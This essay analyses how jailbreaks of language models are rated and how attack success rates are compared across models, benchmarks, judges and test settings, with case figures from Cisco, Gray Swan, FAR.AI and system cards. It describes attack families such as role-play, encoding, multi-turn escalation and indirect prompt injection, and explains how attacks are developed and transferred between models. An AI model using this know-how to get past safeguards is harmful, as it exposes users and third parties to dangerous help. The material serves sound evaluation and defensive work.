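| Cyber Jailbreak Severity | Capability gain 1 out of 4; full marks on the other three axes | Three points below the highest possible total |
| Jailbreak Rating Framework | Capability gain 1 out of 3; 3 out of 3 on the other three axes | 10 out of 12 by addition, but the low gain limits the rating |

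This jailbreak scores near the top under the first two schemes, but the Forum's ceiling should keep its rating well below that because the output adds so little to what attackers already have.

If free tools improve slightly and catch up with it, the JEF score stays at 8.3 because the formula doesn't depend on other tools. On Anthropic's scale, the capability gain falls from 1 to 0, scoring stops, and a jailbreak that was three points from the maximum drops to CJS-0. The Forum's rating changes much less because it was already low. Anthropic's rating therefore depends heavily on the distinction between no gain and a small one, which is probably the hardest for raters to make reliably.

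The ratings are almost reversed for a jailbreak that produces expert-level help, but only on one model from one vendor, for one task and after months of work. If its fidelity is 95%, its JEF score is only 3.4. Its total on Anthropic's scale is also low, unless the raters use their discretion to raise the level. The Forum's floor should keep its rating up because the capability gain is 3. A developer who follows JEF would fix the forum trick first, while one who follows the Forum's framework might well start with the expert-level jailbreak.

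None of the schemes has an axis for what the jailbroken system can access. Resilient Cyber points out that the same technique poses a very different risk in a customer-service chatbot than in a model with access to a company's production systems. Microsoft recommends judging an incident by its consequences, such as unauthorised access, according to Business Standard. The developer can't know every customer's set-up, so customers would have to adjust the ratings themselves. Resilient Cyber expects most won't, because most organisations never adjusted CVSS scores to their own circumstances either.

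### Universal and narrow jailbreaks

Breadth matters most when an attack needs several steps. Suppose an intrusion has five steps, and a jailbreak works on 80% of the kinds of tasks they involve. If its success on each step is independent of the others, it works on all five 33% of the time (0.8⁵). A jailbreak that works on 40% of the tasks does so only 1% of the time. An attacker with a narrow jailbreak has to find others for the steps where it fails, which takes more work and gives the developer more chances to notice the attacker.

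This explains why a developer might tolerate some narrow jailbreaks. In *US tells Anthropic to suspend Fable 5, Mythos 5 access* (Padmanabhan, 2026), Anthropic says it aims to make jailbreaks of Fable 5 either narrow or expensive to produce, and to rely on monitoring to catch the attackers who get through.

People define "universal" differently. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) uses the word for attacks that succeed on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one domain. The Forum gives its top score for scope to a jailbreak that works in two unrelated categories of cyber attack, but this score does not measure the share of requests that succeed within each category. JEF also counts breadth across models and vendors, whereas an attack can be universal in FAR.AI's sense and affect only one model.

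A narrow jailbreak can still be critical if it reveals a serious, unknown flaw in software that millions of computers run. Anthropic lets raters raise the severity level in this case. A search for universal jailbreaks alone can miss such an attack, so FAR.AI's result of zero universal jailbreaks for Fable 5 in July doesn't contradict Amazon's finding in June.

The Fable 5 case also shows that a narrow jailbreak can provoke a drastic response. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* calls Amazon's find an "alleged narrow cyber jailbreak". It also reports a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. GPT-5.6 Sol was another model on which FAR.AI had tried 1,500 combinations without finding a universal jailbreak. A broad search of known techniques can't rule out narrow or universal jailbreaks.

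### Should severity depend on what is already available?

Both cyber schemes rate a jailbreak by what it adds to existing tools. The argument is that fixing a jailbreak prevents little harm if attackers can immediately get the same help elsewhere, and a stricter filter blocks more legitimate work. Anthropic argues that if many models can find a vulnerability, it is better to let Fable 5 find and fix it too.

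But the baseline changes over time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbreak had got a model to discover the flaw before anyone else could, it would have been serious. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so a jailbreak that produces the same output has a capability gain of zero.

A moving baseline is reasonable for deciding what to repair now, since priorities should change when the danger does, but it makes ratings harder to compare over time. If a developer reports ten high-severity jailbreaks one year and two the next, its safeguards may have improved, or free tools may now offer the same help as the jailbreaks. The developer can largely solve this by recording the date of each rating and the tools used for comparison, then re-rating old jailbreaks against the new baseline.

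A more serious objection is that one careless developer can lower the ratings of jailbreaks in everyone else's models. For example, universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 were easy to find in FAR.AI's tests. If raters count the output of a jailbroken Grok as already available, a jailbreak that gets the same help from another company's model adds nothing and scores zero. The developers of two equally weak models could each cite the other's model as a reason not to fix their own, although attackers would lose the help if both models were fixed.

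The Forum advises still using ordinary measures against zero-rated jailbreaks, but this only partly solves the problem, because a developer with limited time will repair the high-rated ones first. It would be better to compare a jailbreak with what other models provide when their safeguards are working, and to note separately whether someone has already broken those safeguards. The comparison shows what the jailbreak would add if every developer's safeguards worked, and the note shows how urgent the repair is now.

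Before the Frontier Model Forum wrote the framework, its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) called the choice of baseline an open question that might benefit from common practices across the industry. Version 1.0 of the framework doesn't fully settle it. According to Tom's Hardware, a capability gain score of 0 means no improvement on existing tools, while 3 means that the jailbroken model performs about as well as it would without safeguards. If the model is weak, both descriptions can be true of the same jailbreak. The 0 presumably takes precedence, but the definition of 3 should also refer to existing tools.

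### Can raters add these scores?

The scores on Anthropic's and the Forum's axes are ordinal, meaning they rank jailbreaks without measuring how much worse one is than another. A capability gain of 4 is worse than a 2, but not necessarily twice as bad. Adding ordinal scores can therefore produce a ranking that depends only on which numbers were chosen for the levels.

In a hypothetical example, raters score two jailbreaks, C and D, on four axes. C gets 4 for capability gain and 1 on each of the other axes, for a total of 7. D gets 2 on every axis, for a total of 8, so D ranks as more serious. If the designers had numbered the top grade 6 instead of 4, the grades would be in the same order, but C would total 9 and rank above D, which would still total 8.

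Multiplying the scores doesn't help. C's product is 4 and D's is 16, but if the top grade were numbered 20, C would rank higher, by 20 to 16. A single zero also makes the whole product zero. On Anthropic's scale, a jailbreak that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets 0 for discoverability, so its product would be zero however dangerous it was.

Addition has a better defence than this suggests. Suppose that one more point on any axis multiplies the risk by the same factor, say three. Then

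risk ∝ 3^gain × 3^breadth × 3^ease × 3^discoverability = 3^(sum of the scores),

and the sum ranks jailbreaks correctly. Anthropic seems to have something like this in mind, since it calls its levels "logarithmic in spirit". The special rule for capability gain fits too. A jailbreak that adds no capability should add no risk, and no finite score on a logarithmic scale can represent zero.

The defence works only if a one-point increase multiplies the risk by the same factor on every axis. Moving from a private technique to a public one may not multiply the risk by the same factor as moving from novice-level to expert-level help. Testing this would require data on real misuse.

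CVSS avoids the assumption by ranking combinations of scores instead of adding up the individual scores. According to the *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023), its designers sorted about 15 million possible combinations into 270 sets and asked experts to compare combinations that represented the sets. They used the comparisons to order the sets from least to most severe. Experts then helped choose the boundaries between levels such as "high" and "critical". The final number comes from a set's position in this order.

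The Forum could do this quite easily, because four axes with four possible scores each give only 4⁴ = 256 combinations, fewer than the CVSS experts had to order. Experts could rank all of them directly and publish the result as a table. The experts might still share mistaken beliefs about which jailbreaks lead to harm, but critics could at least dispute individual entries.

JEF has a milder version of the problem. Most of its inputs are shares of vendors, models or subjects, so a share of 0.8 is twice a share of 0.4, but the weights are still a matter of judgment. Affecting every vendor instead of none adds 2.5 points, slightly less than raising fidelity from 0 to 100% does, and nothing in the formula justifies that relative weighting.

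### Developers who rate their own flaws

Resilient Cyber objects that companies shouldn't own the scale others use to judge their models. A developer usually gains from a low rating, which can spare it bad publicity, costly repairs or, as in June, a government order. Anthropic argued that the Fable 5 jailbreak gave attackers nothing new, and then published a draft that automatically assigns the lowest level to any such jailbreak. The rule may well be right, but Anthropic had an interest in adopting it.

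The best reply is that developers have information that outsiders lack. They can compare a jailbroken model with a version that has no safeguards and search their logs for signs that anyone has used the technique. Outsiders also have their own interests, since a researcher who hopes for a bounty or a rival company that reports a flaw may prefer a high rating.

Anthropic's rule that raters can raise a provisional level but never lower it gives some protection against self-interested ratings, but it doesn't cover the axis scores. A developer that wants a low rating can judge the capability gain to be zero, which ends the scoring before the rule applies.

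Moving the scale to an independent body would only partly help with this. Resilient Cyber recommends organisations such as OWASP, a software security non-profit that is developing its own AI Vulnerability Scoring System. The project's founding members include the article's author, as he acknowledges, and representatives of Google, Microsoft and Anthropic. Government agencies, banks and universities are also involved, which makes it harder for one company to shape the rules, but someone still has to apply them to each jailbreak.

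For serious cases, the developer and an outside rater could score the jailbreak separately and publish their scores on every axis, along with the tools they used as a baseline. If they had done this for Fable 5 and disagreed only on capability gain, they could have settled much of the argument by giving the same code to the weaker models without indicating where the flaws were.

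## When success rates can be compared across models and attack sets

People mostly use attack success rates for comparisons, such as between two models or between this year's version and last year's. Chouldechova and colleagues explain what such a comparison involves by describing a clinical trial. Researchers randomly assign patients to the standard treatment or a new one. Three years later, 40% of the first group and 65% of the second are still alive.

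Nobody can dispute that 65 is more than 40, but this is only a *descriptive* claim about the people in the trial. If the researchers say that the new treatment would also keep more future patients alive, they are making an *inferential* claim, which depends on how many patients they had and how they recruited them. If they call the treatment superior, they are making an *evaluative* claim, which also depends on whether three-year survival is the right measure, given the side effects and cost.

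Now replace the treatments with two jailbreaks that succeed 40% and 65% of the time. The argument about what follows from these rates has four steps:

1. An ASR is an estimate of a bypass probability.
2. This probability has no definite value until someone fixes the success criterion, the distribution of goals and the conditions of the attack.
3. Anyone who says that one model is safer than another, or one attack stronger, is making a claim about two such probabilities and not just about two observed rates.
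4. The comparison is therefore sound if the two probabilities are worth comparing (*conceptual coherence*) and each ASR accurately measures its own probability (*measurement validity*).

Jailbreak researchers made a mistake when they compared the best of 392 replies with a single reply, because the two success rates estimate different probabilities. A medical study would make the same mistake if it compared two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under an old one, and adding patients wouldn't fix it. Confidence intervals don't help either, because they show how much a rate might differ by chance from the probability it estimates, but not whether that probability is the right one.

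A comparison of success rates is sound if it meets both conditions. If it doesn't, its conclusion may still be true, but the two rates are little evidence for it.

The analogy with medicine is imperfect because red teams have a harder task. Medical researchers can recruit from present patients, who resemble future ones. Nobody has a list of future attackers to sample from, and attackers, unlike tumours, change their methods when they learn which ones a model blocks.

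### What identical conditions show

One reply is that this matters only when test conditions differ. If a tester sends the same 500 messages to two models with the same settings and the same judge, she has at least shown which model did worse on those messages.

A comparison limited to particular attacks is sometimes all that anyone needs. A publisher of detective novels wants to know which chatbot is less likely to give away endings when customers try their usual tricks, not which is safer in general, and it can build a test from those tricks. Similarly, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes four models that FAR.AI tested under identical conditions, so it is fair to conclude that some attacks worked on two of them but not on the other two.

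Even the narrower claim needs a judge that is equally accurate on both models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak that succeeded 24% of the time on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet when a judge applied fixed rules. When ChatGPT was the judge, the figures were 64% and 36%. The attack was the same, but changing the judge reversed which model appeared safer. Benchmarks such as HarmBench and JailbreakBench standardise many details of a test, including the length of replies and what the attacker knows about the model. Chouldechova and colleagues regard this as useful but insufficient, because a judge's errors can still differ between models.

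Readers also usually take a table of models ordered by success rate as a safety ranking, even when the notes limit the claim to something narrower. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of the non-profit Redwood Research says it is very difficult to make sure that results are very informative outside the specific settings of a test.

### The mix of attacks

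Two benchmarks can rank the same models in opposite orders, even if each benchmark tests every model identically. Suppose model X fails against 10% of role-play attacks and 40% of encoding attacks, while model Y fails against 30% of role-play attacks and 10% of encoding attacks. On a benchmark with 80% role-play and 20% encoding attacks, X fails less often than Y (16% versus 26%). On a benchmark with the opposite mix, X fails more often (34% versus 14%).

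| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play attacks | 10% | 30% |
| Encoding attacks | 40% | 10% |
| Benchmark with 80% role-play, 20% encoding | 16% | 26% |
| Benchmark with 20% role-play, 80% encoding | 34% | 14% |

X's 16% is a weighted average: 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 40%. X looks safer on the first benchmark and Y on the second, even though the models are unchanged and the benchmarks contain no errors.

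If w is the share of role-play attacks, X's overall rate in per cent is 40 − 30w and Y's is 10 + 20w. Both rates are 22% when w is 0.6. The benchmark's makers therefore determine which model has the lower rate by including more or less than 60% role-play attacks. They may not notice this, particularly if they just collected whatever attacks were easy to find.

No mix of attack families is neutral. If every family gets the same weight, the result depends on how finely the catalogue divides the attacks. If its designers split encoding into three families, for example, encoding gets three quarters of the weight instead of half. Weights based on what real attackers do would predict incidents better, but few people outside the developers have that data, and it would change as soon as attackers learned which family worked. An attacker who already knows which family works will use only that one.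 Against such an attacker, X fails 40% of the time and Y fails 30%, so Y is safer whatever mix the benchmark uses.

A reversal of this kind can happen only if each model is better than the other at something. If X is better in every family, it ranks first on any benchmark used to test both models. But X can still look worse if the two rates come from different benchmarks. Suppose model Z fails against 15% of role-play attacks and 45% of encoding attacks, so it is worse than X at both. Z fails against 21% of attacks on the first benchmark, and X fails against 34% on the second. A buyer who sees only those two figures will choose Z. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox.

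The remedy is to publish a rate for each family so that readers can apply their own weights, just as they can calculate the last two rows of the table from the first two. Each family then needs enough attacks for its rate to be reasonably precise. If a model fails against two of twenty encoding attacks, its rate is 10%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 30%.

### Attacks that suit one of the models

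Two models can also get different scores because of where the attacks came from. Most methods for producing jailbreaks need a model to develop them on. Chouldechova and colleagues call an attack *direct* if the tester developed it on the model under test, and a *transfer* attack if the tester used another model.

Suppose two chatbots, A and B, are equally weak, each failing against 20 of 100 candidate attacks, but only five attacks work on both. A tester who tries all 100 on A, keeps the 20 that work and then runs those on both chatbots will report a success rate of 100% for A and 25% for B. Starting with B would reverse the figures. In the AutoRISE experiments, a set of prompts succeeded about twice as often on the models that the search had attacked as on five others. The other five may have been harder targets, which would explain some of the gap, but the result shows that the bias from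 selecting attacks this way can be large.

The tester can avoid this bias by developing attacks on each chatbot separately with the same budget. The two chatbots then receive different messages, but the procedure is the same. She can also develop the attacks on a third model, though this puts models closely related to it at a disadvantage. FAR.AI's random search avoided the bias because it combined techniques without using any model's replies.

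Public attacks have a different bias, which favours developers who have studied them. Suppose models A and B would each fail against 30% of new attacks. B's developer finds a public list of 100 attacks and trains the model to refuse 80 of them, chosen at random. On that list, A fails against about 30 attacks and B against about six. B is safer than A against someone who copies attacks from the internet, but no safer against someone who writes new ones. Release dates alone can produce such a gap, because a model from 2026 may have learned from a list published in 2025, while a model from 2024 can't have.

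A tester can check whether a developer has patched only the listed attacks by adding fresh attacks from the same families. If model B's attack success rate rises from 6% to 30% on the fresh attacks while model A's stays the same, B's developer has blocked the listed attacks without fixing the underlying weakness. A secret list of attacks, like the one MLCommons keeps, helps only for a while, because testing a commercial model sends the attacks to the company that runs it.

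### Bare models, full products and changed settings

A company can put a filter around a weak model and sell a safer product than a competitor whose stronger model has no filter. If the weak model fails against 25% of attacks and the filter stops 90% of those, the product fails against 2.5%. A competing model that fails against 10% and is sold without a filter does better in a test of bare models, but its failure rate as a product is four times as high. Buyers should compare products, while engineers who plan to add their own filter should compare bare models.

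A difference in success rates is also harder to attribute to the model when the target is a whole system or several interacting agents. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that these targets have many more sources of variation than a model alone.

A single setting can affect the success rate more than the choice of model. In Cisco's tests, multi-turn attacks succeeded 88% of the time on xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning off, the default. With reasoning on, which lets the model work through a problem before it replies, the rate was more than 40 percentage points lower. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*, the researchers found no public benchmark or model card that reported this kind of variation. If a table lists Grok 4.1 Fast only once and doesn't state the reasoning setting, the model's rank could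 therefore vary widely depending on which setting was tested.

### Cisco's single-turn and multi-turn tests

The Grok result comes from a May 2026 Cisco study of 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. The researchers sent the models roughly 30,000 single-turn prompts and made nearly 7,000 multi-turn attacks in more than 1,400 conversations. In the multi-turn tests, the attacker could respond to a refusal by rephrasing the request, adopting a persona or escalating gradually.

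| Model | Single-turn ASR | Multi-turn ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude models | Low single digits | 11–16% |
| GPT-5.4 | Low single digits | Nearly 25% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | About 18% | 73% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | Relatively high | About 8% |

The ranking changed with the type of test. The Claude models were best at refusing single messages, while Nova 2 Lite had the lowest multi-turn attack success rate of all 15 models. For more than half the models, the single-turn and multi-turn rates were at least 15 points apart. Cisco's main point is that buyers would learn little from single-turn scores alone about how these models hold up in a long conversation, and this seems well supported.

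It is less clear how much of the gap comes from the extra turns. Attacks on all three Amazon models succeeded less often in the multi-turn tests. Extra turns alone can't explain this, because an attacker with several turns can always begin with the best single-turn attack. The two tests used different attacks. The most successful single-turn procedures included Imposter AI and another that lightly paraphrased the request. The multi-turn attacks belonged to five strategy families, among them breaking a request into pieces and reframing it after a refusal. Gemini's rise of 55 points is therefore partly due to the different attacks, much like the difference between the two benchmarks for X and Y.

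Cisco could isolate the effect of the extra turns by giving the same attacker the same goals twice, once with a single message and once with a conversation that may begin with that message. The conversation's success rate could then be lower only by chance, and the difference between the two rates would measure how much the extra turns helped the attacker.

Within each strategy family, success rates differed widely between the most and least vulnerable models. This is another reason to publish rates by family, as Cisco recommends for every new model.

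Cisco has a commercial interest in these results because it offers a tool for checking AI models for vulnerabilities, and it benefits when buyers conclude that published scores aren't enough. It used that tool in an earlier study of open-weight models, described in ITPro's *Some of the most popular open weight AI models show ‘profound susceptibility’*. Multi-turn success rates in that study ranged from about 26% for a small Gemma model to 93% for Mistral Large-2. Cisco's interest doesn't make the measurements wrong, but it is a reason to want them repeated independently, especially the choice of attacks.

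### Gray Swan's tracker

In December 2026 Gray Swan launched a much larger public comparison. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has 17 benchmarks and separate reports on 78 models. Two of the benchmarks measure how well safeguards hold when attackers ask for help with chemical and biological weapons, using both single-turn and multi-turn jailbreaks. Each covers 54 models and gives the chance of a break within one attempt. These were the results for three of the newest models:

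| Model | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

The company writes its own benchmarks and keeps the items private so that they stay out of training data. It gets its attacks from the Arena, its public competitions, where participants don't know which models they are attacking. This precaution is sensible because participants who knew the names might concentrate on the models with the worst reputations.

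The tracker doesn't use the same number of attempts for every test. For indirect prompt injection, it reports success rates within 15 attacks. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Gemini's 2.3% can't be meaningfully compared with GPT-6.2 Sol's 2.3% on the chemical test, which is the rate within one attempt. The single-attempt figures for weapons also leave out the effect of sustained pressure, which the tracker found weakens these safeguards.

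In the Arena's November 2026 competition, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages. Only 2.8% of the messages broke a model, but 1,179 people, or 26%, broke a model at least once. The rate per message ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron. These figures depend on who attacked which model and for how long, so small differences mean little. Those factors are less likely to explain a gap as wide as the one between Terra and Nemotron.

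Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings, according to iAfrica. That is better than having developers pay for their own scores, but it doesn't remove every conflict of interest. Gray Swan's *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* advertises evaluations to the developers of frontier models. Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI among the companies Gray Swan works for, and notes that its co-founder Zico Kolter sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Nvidia's Nemotron came last on prompt injection even though Gray Swan developed 12 new benchmarks with Nvidia, which is some evidence that business ties don't determine the results.

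Gray Swan's tracker and FAR.AI's leaderboard both cover jailbreaks for chemical and biological weapons, but they can rank the same two models in opposite orders because FAR.AI counts universal jailbreaks, while Gray Swan measures how often an attempt succeeds. Suppose a tester tries 100 attacks on every goal in a domain. On model P, each attack works on 5% of the goals, so P has an average success rate of 5% and no universal jailbreak. On model Q, one attack works on 80% of the goals and the other 99 never work. Q's average success rate is only 0.8%, but it has one universal jailbreak, and an attacker who finds it doesn't need any others.

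The two organisations also tested different models with different attacks, months apart. The four models FAR.AI tested in July included GPT-5.6 Sol, while Gray Swan's newest reports cover GPT-6.2 Sol. The two rankings can't be merged, and a model's place in one is weak evidence of its place in the other. Someone choosing a model could still use both, as separate measures of how often attacks get through and how easily an attacker can find a reusable one. If the same developer did badly on both, that would be more worrying than either result alone.

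### Comparing each model with itself

MLCommons took another approach in version 0.5 of its jailbreak benchmark. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, describe a design in which each model is its own point of comparison. The tester sends a set of hazardous prompts without any attack and records the safe rate, which is the share of replies that don't break the policy. She then applies publicly known jailbreaks to the prompts and records the safe rate again, with the same judge. The benchmark's main figure is the difference:

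resilience gap = safe rate without attack − safe rate under attack.

If a model gives safe replies to 92% of the plain prompts and 74% of the jailbroken ones, its resilience gap is 18 percentage points. Goel and colleagues suggest that organisations set a maximum acceptable gap for each hazard and retest whenever the model changes.

This design removes some false differences. Suppose the set accidentally contains harmless prompts, and the judge counts every answer to them as unsafe. If a model answers them both with and without the jailbreak, its two safe rates fall by the same amount and the gap between them doesn't change. An ordinary ASR would count all those answers as successful attacks.

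Judge errors only partly cancel when two rounds are compared. If the judge's error rates are the same in both rounds, the measured gap equals the true gap multiplied by (TPR − FPR). With a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3, a true gap of 20 points would be measured as 12. But even an identical judge's error rates may change between rounds if the jailbreak changes the form of the replies. Suppose the true safe rate is 90% in both rounds, but the judge's FPR rises from 0.3 to 0.4 on the replies to jailbreaks. The measured safe rate then falls from 64% to 55%, a gap of 9 points, although the true safe rate hasn't changed.

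An unsafe model can also have a small gap. A model that replies safely to 95% of plain prompts and 80% of jailbroken ones has a gap of 15 points. One that replies safely to only 75% and 70% has a gap of 5 points, although it is less safe on both. A model that always complies has no gap, because a jailbreak can't make it any worse. The gap measures how much an attack changes a model's behaviour, so it should be reported alongside the two safe rates rather than in place of them.

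Version 0.5 took its text prompts from a practice set that MLCommons provides for development. If a developer has trained a model on these prompts, its safe rate without an attack may be too high. The gap between that rate and the safe rate under attack would then widen if the training didn't carry over to the jailbroken versions. Goel and colleagues didn't intend their results to rank developers. They tested only open-weight models and reported the results anonymously, because MLCommons uses its 0.5 releases to try out a method.

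### How uncertain a difference is

Suppose a tester has fixed all these problems and sends the same 400 attacks to two models, X and Y. X fails against 80 (20%) and Y against 60 (15%). She still has to decide whether the difference of five percentage points could be due to chance.

If she treats the two rates as separate samples, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.20 × 0.80 / 400 + 0.15 × 0.85 / 400) ≈ 2.7 percentage points.

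The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the difference, from about −0.3 to 10.3 points. It includes zero, so the models might be equally safe.

But this calculation throws away useful information, because both models faced the same attacks. Some attacks are strong and break both models, while others are weak and break neither. The tester can match the results attack by attack:

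| | Y resisted | Y failed |
|---|---|---|
| X resisted | 310 | 10 |
| X failed | 30 | 50 |

The models behaved alike on 360 attacks, which don't help to tell them apart. Only the other 40 contribute to the difference. If b is the number of attacks that broke only X, and c the number that broke only Y, then

difference = (b − c) / n,

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n.

With b = 30, c = 10 and n = 400, the difference is still five points, but the standard error is now only about 1.6 points. The interval runs from 1.9 to 8.1 points and no longer includes zero. A paired comparison is usually more precise, and the only extra requirement is to keep the results for each attack, which can't be recovered from two published percentages.

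This calculation assumes that the 400 results are independent. They usually aren't. Suppose the tester had 40 goals and made ten attempts at each. If X gives away the ending of *The Glass Orchard* on one attempt, it is more likely to do so on the next, so ten attempts at one book contain less information than one attempt at each of ten books. With m attempts per goal and a correlation of ρ between the results for the same goal, the effective number of attempts is

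n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

For paired results, ρ is the correlation between the differences. If ρ is 0.3, the 400 attempts give only about as much information as 108 independent ones. The standard error nearly doubles to 3.0 points, and the interval widens to between −0.9 and 10.9, so it now includes zero.

The tester can calculate the standard error without knowing ρ. For each of the 40 goals, she takes the difference between the two models' success rates. The average of these differences is the overall difference, and their standard deviation divided by √40 is its standard error. In this example, a standard deviation of 19 points gives the same standard error of 3.0 points. Ten more attempts at each goal would narrow the interval only a little, while adding new goals would narrow it much more.

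The interpretation of Cisco's results could depend on whether attacks in the same conversation tend to succeed or fail together. If Cisco divided its work evenly, each model faced about 465 multi-turn attacks in about 93 conversations. Attacks succeeded nearly 25% of the time against GPT-5.4 and at most 16% of the time against any Claude model. If all the attacks were independent, the nine-point difference would have a margin of error of about five points either way. If the attacks within each conversation nearly always had the same result, the margin would be about twelve points, and the difference could be due to chance. Gemini's rate of 73% is so far above the other two that chance would not explain the gap under either assumption.

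One role-play attack tried on 400 goals is still a single example of role-play. A tester who wants to compare how well models X and Y resist role-play attacks in general needs to try several, and her confidence interval should reflect how much the results vary between those attacks.

Uncertainty also matters for rules on releasing models. Cisco proposes holding back a new version if any of the three most successful attack procedures, or any of the three worst content types, regresses by more than 3 points. Suppose a company tests each procedure with 200 prompts, drawn afresh for each version, and the true success rate stays at 10%. An unchanged model would still appear at least 3 points worse about one time in six. Reducing this to one time in forty would take roughly 770 prompts per procedure for each version. Using the same prompts for both versions would lower that number.

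Rankings of many models need even more caution. A table of 54 models, the number in Gray Swan's chemical and biological tests, contains 1,431 pairs. If all 54 models were equally safe and someone tested every pair at the usual 5% level, about 72 pairs would appear to differ. Evaluators can avoid many of these false differences by grouping models they can't tell apart instead of ranking each one separately.

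## What red-team reports contain and leave out

Published red-team reports mostly contain percentages calculated from a much larger set of records. They seldom include the result of every attack, which a reader needs to compare two models attack by attack, or the models' replies, which a reader needs to check the judge. The full records determine what anyone can check later, even if the tester keeps parts of them private.

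### The record of one finding

Suppose the publisher's tester gets the chatbot to name a murderer and wants a colleague to be able to repeat the test next year. Her record might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Goal | Get the murderer's name in *The Glass Orchard* (spoiler policy, version 2, clause 1) |
| Attack family | Role-play and other invented settings |
| Attack version | Quiz template 3; text in a restricted file, with checksum |
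| Target | Chatbot build of 4 May; system prompt version 6; temperature 0.7 |
| Active safeguards | Refusal training and output filter on; input filter off |
| Attempts | 20, each in a new conversation |
| Raw responses | All 20 replies, stored in full |
| Judge | Name-search rule, version 2; one person also read every reply |
| Verdict | Correct name in 2 of 20 replies |
| Severity | Low: several fan sites already give the ending |

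The entry contains no attack text, so the publisher can show it to outsiders without giving them a working prompt. A colleague with access to the restricted file can still repeat the test. The checksum, a short code calculated from the file, changes if anyone edits the text, so she can confirm that she has the right version.

The same result could be badly reported as "Red-teamers bypassed the chatbot's safeguards on 100% of the titles tested." This is literally true, because the tester tried only one title and got the name at least once. But the success rate per attempt was 10%, with a 95% interval from about 3% to 30%, and the input filter was off, so no customer uses the system she tested. The publisher's press office could just as truthfully write that the chatbot "resisted 90% of attacks", and a reader would not guess that both sentences describe the same twenty messages.

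The target's version matters because developers repair their systems. VentureBeat reports that outside testers broke GPT-5 in 89% of attempts at first, and in fewer than 1% within two weeks of patching. The 89% figure is misleading without a date because it describes the system before it was patched.

With the full replies, someone can later apply a better judge to every attempt, including those the first judge counted as failures. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) describes attacks from four families on Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, with 7,826 harmful goals and hundreds of thousands of attempts. The researchers used HackAgent, an open-source tool that logs every attempt, and had every apparent success judged again independently. This second check removes false positives but can't find successes that the first judge missed.

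If software wrote the attack, the record also has to describe how. A language model that rewrites prompts may produce a different one each time, so Maple and colleagues ask benchmark builders to document the procedure and control its parameters. One reason is that outside auditors can't verify a claim of broad coverage if nobody can explain why the benchmark includes some attacks and not others.

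### What the summary has to add

A tester with perfect records can still mislead readers through her choice of denominator. Suppose she sends a chatbot forty encoded questions. It can't decode twenty-five of them and answers with nonsense, and it answers six of the other fifteen with a murderer's name. Her success rate is 15% if she divides by forty and 40% if she excludes the garbled cases. An attacker who relies on this encoding would succeed 15% of the time, while the 40% measures how often the safeguards fail once the chatbot understands the question. Readers need all three counts (forty, twenty-five and six) to see which rate she chose.

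Each attack family needs its own row, with the number of goals, the attempts per goal and an interval.

The summary should also include searches that find nothing. Suppose a developer commissions five separate red-team campaigns, each with a 30% chance of finding nothing. The chance that at least one finds nothing is 83% (1 − 0.7⁵). If the developer publishes only that one, readers will see a true but nearly worthless clean result. Announcing each campaign before it starts would prevent this, because readers would notice if the results never appeared. Gray Swan's promise to publish every result from its tracker helps, but outsiders can hold it to that promise only for tests they know about.

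When FAR.AI launched its leaderboard, it reported its failed searches and the size of the search. But in the subheading of *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap*, it says that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol "did not fail once" because it found no *universal* jailbreaks for them. An attack that worked on half the goals in a domain would not have counted, so the models may have given harmful answers many times.

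Reports also change after publication. Artificial Analysis keeps the launch results of its safety index in a fixed article and puts new ones on a separate live leaderboard, so readers can still check figures quoted in December. OpenAI lists dated changes at the top of the GPT-6 Astra system card, including a correction to health scores that a misconfigured test had distorted.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclose

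OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* on 3 September 2026. Anthropic published its card for Claude Opus 5 on 24 July, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives some of that card's main figures. Both companies have since released newer models, but these cards show what they currently report.

| Test | Attacks | Attempts or cases | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
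| OpenAI, Astra: fixed jailbreak set | Written by attacking models such as GPT-Red | One list for all models | Refusal rates with 95% intervals |
| OpenAI, Astra: multi-turn jailbreaks | Adaptive attackers from internal exercises | A range of attempt budgets | Better than earlier models at resisting every attempt |
| OpenAI, Astra: indirect injection | 1,810 selected attacks from Gray Swan | Within 15 attempts | 8.5% (GPT-5.6 Sol: 27.0%) |
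| Anthropic, Opus 5: browser injection | Injections aimed at a browser agent | 129 scenarios | 0% |
| Anthropic, Opus 5: indirect injection | Gray Swan's benchmark | Within 15 attempts | 2.0% (Opus 4.8: 5.5%) |

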